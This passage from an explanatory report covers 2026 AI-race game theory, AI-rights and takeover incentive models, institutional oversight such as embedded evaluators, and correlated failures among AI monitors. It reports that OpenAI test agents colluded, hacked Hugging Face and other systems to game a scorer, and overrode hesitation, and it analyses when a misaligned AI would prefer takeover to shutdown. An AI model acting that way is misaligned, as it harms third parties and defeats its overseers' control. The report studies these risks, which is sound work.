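Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of profits, but it also risks disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this risk as an "effective hazard", the constant risk per unit of time that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk, which may rise over time. When the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no agreement to pace can last.

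When a rival will never stop racing, slowing down is worthwhile for the leading firm only if the danger it avoids is greater than the higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. This cutoff is the amount of its own growth the leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety, while the rival's capability grows just as fast as before. A firm that is behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends only on the leader's position relative to the threshold.

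In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

In the racing-only region, both firms want to race, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. They count only their own profits, not any harm to others, and the risk to those profits is small enough to accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the social losses.

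### Who slows down first?

The middle region is a stag hunt. At an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.4 per unit of a firm's initial profit, and racing together is worth 0.3448. Both firms prefer pacing together, but neither can bring it about alone.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that has reached the safety threshold at a capability of 0.20 while its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the racing rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, slowing down was worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start, because it gave up its lead for a brief period of safety.

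If the rival instead begins to pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. By slowing down, the leader gains roughly 0.025 if the rival reciprocates and loses roughly 0.005 if it doesn't. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival has at least a 17% chance of reciprocating.

That result is encouraging when the lead is small, but a leader has more to lose by giving up a bigger one. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead in capability would refuse to slow down even if it were certain that its rival would reciprocate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is dangerous because a careful leader could be overtaken, whereas in this model a close race makes restraint easier because the leader loses little by letting its rival catch up. Restraint also makes power more equal, which supporters of distribution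 would welcome but a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead might not.

An agreement that would have worked early can fail later, even if nobody's aims have changed, because firms that have already passed the threshold face danger and earn less while they wait for safety to catch up. With the same constant hazard, two tied firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they would race on until a disaster stopped them.

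Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard favour pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is enough to rule out permanent racing. Safety progress helps because it lets firms grow quickly without taking risks.

Making it less dangerous to pass the threshold can increase the total danger, unless something other than fear for their profits is holding firms back. Suppose an emergency measure cuts the constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 without raising the threshold itself. Firms that had been pacing at no risk would now prefer to race, and they would run about a 33% risk of disaster in each unit of time.

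### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is, but AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time and affects profits and risk only once the firm deploys it.

A firm can now break a pacing agreement by racing in secret. When its rival finds out, the rival can race too, but it can't undo the lead the first firm has built. If the model stays hidden for a time *L*, that lead is (1 − *g*)*L*, so longer secrecy makes cheating more valuable.

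With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.3448 if the other firm notices at once, which is less than the 0.4 from pacing. The value of cheating rises the longer a firm can hide its models, and passes 0.4 at about 0.61 units of time. With longer secrecy, the game changes from a stag hunt to something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm can trust the other to pace even though both still prefer pacing to racing.

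Secrecy makes no difference when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, where joint pacing is impossible however short the delay. It also makes no difference at or above the higher cutoff, where joint pacing can last however long the delay because getting ahead isn't worth the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Their model probably understates the case for such commitments because it assumes that a hidden AI system poses no danger until deployment. A misaligned system could sabotage research or escape while the company is still using it privately.

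### When does information help?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams learn how strong they or their rivals are and then choose their precautions once, so a weak team has reason to take fewer precautions and nobody can respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that information can make restraint possible when firms keep watching each other's progress, because a firm that breaks an agreement knows the other will soon stop cooperating.

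This suggests that governments should care about when and how rivals share information. A one-off announcement that two companies are nearly tied might make both more reckless, while continuous inspection that would expose a secret training run can support an agreement. In practice, information about capabilities is hard to separate from information about compliance, because an inspector who checks that a company isn't racing also learns how capable its models are.

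Even information about conduct doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can stop development but can't restart it. When one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random delay.

In the paper's main example, each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would too. If a unit of time is a year, the firms' discount rate is 10% and a race has about a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a year. Yet if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, it can be an equilibrium for both to race forever, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind while its unaware rival kept racing and the danger continued. If firms notice any sooner than that on average, both eventually stop in every equilibrium.

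Distrust complicates this. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Take two firms that each see only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. With such a high hazard, even this small chance can be enough for cooperation, but whether it is depends on the speed of detection:

- If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms may both stop on an agreed date. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would mean running a terrible risk for too long.
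- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes attractive. Each firm wants to see the other stop first, so neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

As monitoring improves, it can therefore destroy an agreement before it becomes good enough to support one. For example, two governments with mediocre inspections might each refuse to close their data centres until they see the other's shut down. The exact figures depend on the example modelled.

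### Trade as a way out of war with AI

In all these models, the players are developers, and AI is a source of accidents. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead model a game between people and misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the systems down or retraining them to have different goals counts as an attack by people. The table lists people's payoff first.

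| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters. That order reflects current law, under which a company owns its AI system and may delete it at any time. The company has good reason to delete it if a better-aligned replacement would be more useful, and the state would back the company against a system that resisted.

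Punishing AI systems for bad behaviour wouldn't help, because a system that expects deletion has nothing to lose. A more promising idea is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or needlessly reprogrammed, though people could still make them work. Salib and Goldstein model this by moving a payoff of 1,500 from people to AI systems when people exploit the systems and the systems obey. People then get 3,500 and the AI systems 1,500. Neither side gains by changing course, because AI systems would get only 1,000 by rebelling and people only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

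This peace is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AI systems from rebelling, people would have to give them more than 1,000, leaving less than 2,999 for themselves. People can get 3,000 by leaving the systems alone, so they would no longer choose the arrangement that keeps the peace. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people give something up for every protection they grant. And if people expect AI systems to grow stronger, people have a reason to attack while they can still win.

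Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless because the winner of a war could destroy the court meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each earns 5,001 after 1,667 deals, slightly more than either could gain from a surprise attack. Unlike a right against deletion, trade makes both sides better off, so each has a reason to keep its promises.

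Many small deals can lead to peace only if the sides don't discount future deals too heavily. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals before trade wins. But even an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a finite value today, which exceeds 5,000 only if each side discounts the next deal by less than 0.06%. Daily trade would meet this condition at an annual discount of up to about 20%. Monthly trade would meet it only if the deals were much larger or the sides were extremely patient.

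Trade also leaves the bad outcome possible. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking than by trading, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The prisoner's dilemma has become another stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Contract rights therefore work much better when both sides expect large gains from trade and each can see that the other does too.

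Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if people have nothing left to sell. They think comparative advantage, which the Foresight Institute also cites, could keep people useful as trading partners long after AI surpasses them at every task. They also exclude systems powerful enough to defeat humanity without risk, which are the systems MIRI worries about most.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, is less hopeful. He considers one AI system that earns a reward of 1 in every period until people shut it down. It can also seize control, at some cost, and then earn the reward forever. In his main example, the system values each period 1% less than the one before, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down in any period. Remaining under human control is worth about 50 to the system and a takeover is worth 99 minus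 its cost, so the system attacks if the cost is below about 49. Saklakov shows that if an AI system loses nothing by attacking, there is no stable peace, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

Saklakov's remedy is alignment, which would make the system itself count harm to people as a huge loss. But Salib and Goldstein's remedy could also work under the same formula. If trade with people doubled the system's reward during peace, and a takeover ended that trade, peace would be worth about 100, slightly more than even a takeover that involved no losses. Lowering the chance of shutdown would also help. If that chance were 0.1% per period, peace would be worth about 91 even without trade, and a takeover would be worthwhile only if the losses from it were less than 8.

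That second route has a drawback, since it makes the system safer by weakening people's ability to stop it. Saklakov also assumes that an attempted takeover always succeeds. A realistic chance of failure would make attacking less attractive, which is one reason to keep improving security whatever legal rights AI systems receive.

Neither model shows whether having several AI systems would be safer. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player because copies with the same goals might act together, and Saklakov leaves the question for later work. The timing model in *The Polarity Problem* includes threats between AI systems but not bargaining, so none of the three models tests MIRI's prediction that rival systems would make a deal at people's expense.

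### A third firm, and numbers nobody has measured

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* comes closest to the current situation of AI companies, but it models only two firms, so it can't show whether a third would make pacing harder. *Racing to Ruin* goes slightly further, because its upper limit on how far a race can go applies to any number of firms if everyone sees immediately when one stops. The last firm still racing would want to stop at the limit, so the second-to-last firm can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

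That chain breaks if one firm won't stop. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.4 would race whatever its rivals did. Suppose each rival independently has a 5% chance of holding such a view. The chance that no rival holds one is 95% with one rival and 63% with nine. Real developers disagree about the risk far more than the firms in these models, which all know exactly how dangerous the technology is.

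Another common argument for why larger groups cooperate less applies only partly to an AI catastrophe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes models in which each person who defects gains a fixed amount and everyone shares the harm. If racing earns a developer 1 unit and causes 6 units of harm, a developer in a group of three bears 2 units and has reason to stop. In a group of ten, it bears only 0.6 units and keeps racing. This reasoning works for pollution, but in an extinction each developer loses everything, however many others there are.

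Fudenberg and Koh also assume that developers' choices don't affect the speed of safety progress. But AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. A race might slow this research by drawing researchers and computers into building more capable models, or speed it up because better models help with alignment. Having more developers might produce more ideas about safety or only more duplicated work. Any of these effects would move the cutoffs, so the model can't show whether distributing power makes restraint more or less likely overall.

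Nobody has measured *α*, *β*, *g* or the hazard, and the length of a unit of time is also undetermined. If firms discount future profits at 10% a year, the discount rate of 3 in the example makes one unit 30 years long. A hazard of 0.9 then means a risk of about 3% a year, and pacing could continue until models stay hidden for about 18 years. If firms discount at 100% a year, perhaps because they expect the market to change completely, one unit is three years. The hazard is then 30% a year, and pacing fails once models stay hidden for about 22 months.

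## Whether institutions restrain AI developers in practice

In the game-theoretic models, rival developers hold back when each expects the others to do the same and someone would notice cheating. During 2026, AI companies and governments tried several times to create those conditions.

Some attempts at restraint are stronger evidence than others. If a chief executive only says that AI should slow down, this may persuade rivals to cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise counts for more if it is specific enough that others can tell when the company breaks it. Acts that outsiders can verify are better evidence, and the best evidence is an act in which a developer gives up money or part of its lead.

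| Month in 2026 | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US government makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Costly act, under compulsion |
| July | AI company employees ask for tools to slow AI development | Statement |
| September | Anthropic offers outside evaluators access to its work | Promise |
| September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety | Promise |
| October | Evaluators start work inside Anthropic | Verified act |
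| October | OpenAI says it has fixed gaps in its monitoring | Statement, not yet verified |
| November | Britain proposes an international compact | Statement |

### A petition and a three-step plan

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Almost a quarter of them were anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later put the total at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Boaz Barak, who opposes reserving powerful AI for a privileged few.

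The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They feared that once AI could do AI research, its capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

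OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore weak evidence that employees can restrain their employers, but it publicly showed that people at rival companies shared a worry.

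In mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the race seemed almost to have paused, although no formal agreement existed. Then, in September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. He proposed three steps:

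1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step doesn't slow anything down, but Amodei considers it essential for checking any later agreement to slow down. The second step would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

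*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside reviews and supervision by independent boards. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

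It is hard to tell whether anyone has slowed down since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, in November. The release is consistent with Amodei's plan, because he had said that progress would still seem fast and that pacing would not mean halting training, so outsiders can't judge from new releases whether a company is pacing itself. On the day of the accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might have cost OpenAI money, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

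### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

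Whether a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead depends on how the rule limits progress. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rival scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year. A speed limit that halves everyone's progress keeps the gap at 20 points, and the rival needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's present level. A ceiling of 110 points would let the rival catch up in 18 months. Plan A includes such a ceiling.

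Amodei has proposed speed limits and says a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Both the proposal and the claim make the critics' suspicion more plausible. This suspicion is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limit, though Amodei may still be right about the danger.

Amodei also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell that to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition can make developers more careful in this way, though the evidence is his own account. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s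 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the influence on rivals doesn't justify the speedup, since he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic quickly gave the access it had promised. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its results. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reserved the right to remove confidential information from what they publish.

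Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

Even so, the public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, the company had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk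 report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Finding this out did not give METR any power to act on it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that some of those employees have desks in its building. These are serious objections to relying on METR to stop a dangerous project, but weaker ones to using it as a source of information, since its findings were less flattering to Anthropic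 than the company's public report.

OpenAI also let outsiders test how it monitors its own AI agents. Over three weeks in July and August, the AI safety group METR found gaps in the monitoring, which OpenAI then took steps to close (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). METR had not checked the fixes when it published its findings, according to Reuters (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

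Reviews like these depend on insiders who feel free to talk to the evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

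Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company needs to protect some secrets, including details that would help someone attack its systems. But when the company alone decides which conversations with an evaluator are acceptable, other employees may say less than they are allowed to. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

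### Voluntary testing and compulsory withdrawal

The US government tried both voluntary cooperation and compulsion. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days, and that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI. According to Fortune (2026), Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

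Officials reviewed the framework's details with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that these details included a classified threshold for the testing. In November, the administration was still declining to publish information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). This secrecy may keep sensitive test results from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies are cooperating.

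Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it by tier. These actions clearly burdened the developers. But Fortune found that the government acted with few rules and little transparency, and Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

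States can also regulate AI companies. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a fine could hardly outweigh what it might gain by racing. The law is more useful for making companies disclose what they are doing, which gives courts, journalists and other governments information they can act on.

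Congress has done little so far, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and hold all frontier developers to a safe pace. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with the federal law. Other authorities could then still act if one failed.

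### Talks between countries

A slowdown in the United States alone would let other countries catch up and race ahead. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it wouldn't let either country see whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model. They would need that information for an agreement to pace AI development.

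China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. American critics make a similar accusation about incumbents. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips, so the Chinese government could see the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. The restrictions give the United States something to bargain with, but Amodei has not offered to trade them away.

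On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham intends to pursue it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, whose members include the United States and China. No country has yet had to give anything up for it. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. For now, the proposal may therefore delay binding rules in Britain.

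### Who could stop a developer?

In 2026, distributed institutions were better at finding problems than at stopping anyone. Evaluators and journalists revealed facts that companies had reason not to disclose, and AI companies made public commitments that others can now hold them to. But in the clearest case of an institution forcing a leading developer to hold back, a single national government made Anthropic withdraw its models, using a power that the government's own officials could apply or lift within weeks.

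This complicates both sides of the argument about distribution. It shows that a government can make a company stop selling a model, even when the company has powerful rivals and strong commercial incentives. But a government with enough discretion to overrule the company could also use it to favour loyal companies or take control of the technology. Courts and legislatures would have to check the government, and they have barely begun to do so.

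The restraint also came late. Testing a model before release, or withdrawing it afterwards, protects the public from misuse by customers. It does much less to restrain a company that uses the model internally to build the next one, which is the concern *Pacing the Frontier* raises. Embedded evaluators can see that work but can't halt it.

The outside checks are also less separate than they look. METR evaluates Anthropic and also took part in the review of OpenAI, so a problem that its methods miss could go undetected at both companies. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, which should help if they examine the same risks in different ways.

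Rivalry between countries weakened the checks within the United States when Trump objected to the stricter draft of his order because of China. A world with one dominant AI power would not have had that reason to avoid stricter rules, but it might also have had fewer outsiders looking for faults. The events of 2026 offer no example of such a world for comparison.

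## Whether many AI systems fail independently

Using several AI systems as checks adds much more safety if they fail independently. Suppose three AI monitors watch another AI system, and each misses 10% of the problems. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of problems get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each monitor's misses come from one shared cause, such as a type of attack that was absent from all their training data. All three then miss the same 5% of problems, so a problem is about 50 times as likely to get through. Adding a fourth monitor with the same gap would hardly help.

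Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that some AI systems would be advocates for humanity also depends on the systems' values being independent. With 20 systems that each have a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance of at least one advocate is 88% if their values are independent, but 10% if they all turn out the same way.

### How alike are the models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

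Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen's estimate from how often pairs of models failed together was about 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that they all fail at once. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

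*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent voters a group of models is worth. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the group is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent voters. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that 17 models that answer questions about images were together worth fewer than three independent voters.

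Voting works badly in these conditions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5%. But a safety monitoring system can let a single alarm stop an action, and then the important figure is how often all the models miss the same problem. The table compares that rate with the best single model's error rate in Kohli's test, the Colombian law test and two of Chen's smaller tests.

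| Test | Models | Best model wrong | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 28.2% | 5.1% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| Mixture of general tests | 15 | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Harder general test | 15 | 15.0% | 3.0% |

Using many models would reduce misses to between about a half and a sixth of the best model's, but if the errors were independent, the last column would be almost zero. Letting any monitor stop an action also produces more false alarms. If nine monitors each independently object to 1% of harmless actions, together they will block almost 9%.

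Shared errors could also lead rival governments to misjudge a crisis in the same way, even if each consults a different company's model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although on different questions.

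The evidence is more disputed for questions with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and found that different models' replies to the same request had an average similarity of 71–82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to the same request will look similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed the original study's threshold for strong similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and people may also mention rivers often.

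### Where the likeness comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to make them follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that changing a model's basic architecture might not make its errors much more different from those of other models.

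Many companies also adapt the same open-weight model. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. Models may also learn from each other's outputs, because a developer deliberately trains on them or because AI-written text has spread across the web. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the similarity they found, but they can't confirm it because companies keep their training data secret.

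Some questions make a particular mistake likely. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked plausible. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend.

Choosing a monitor from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

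A monitor's accuracy often matters more than whether it comes from a different model family. If two monitors each miss 10% of problems, the probability that both miss a given problem is 1% + 9% × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this probability from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping *r* at 0.36 and halving each monitor's miss rate reduces it to about 2%. A more accurate monitor from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family, at least for catching unintentional mistakes.

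### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some had impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

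The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they thought an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and into OpenAI's research systems. They gained nothing on the test, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

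After the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined. Many recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others refused to take part, and OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

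About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and almost all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is therefore much better evidence about copies of one model than about systems from rival companies. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and it believes this taught them to seek out other agents even where it had not allowed them to communicate.

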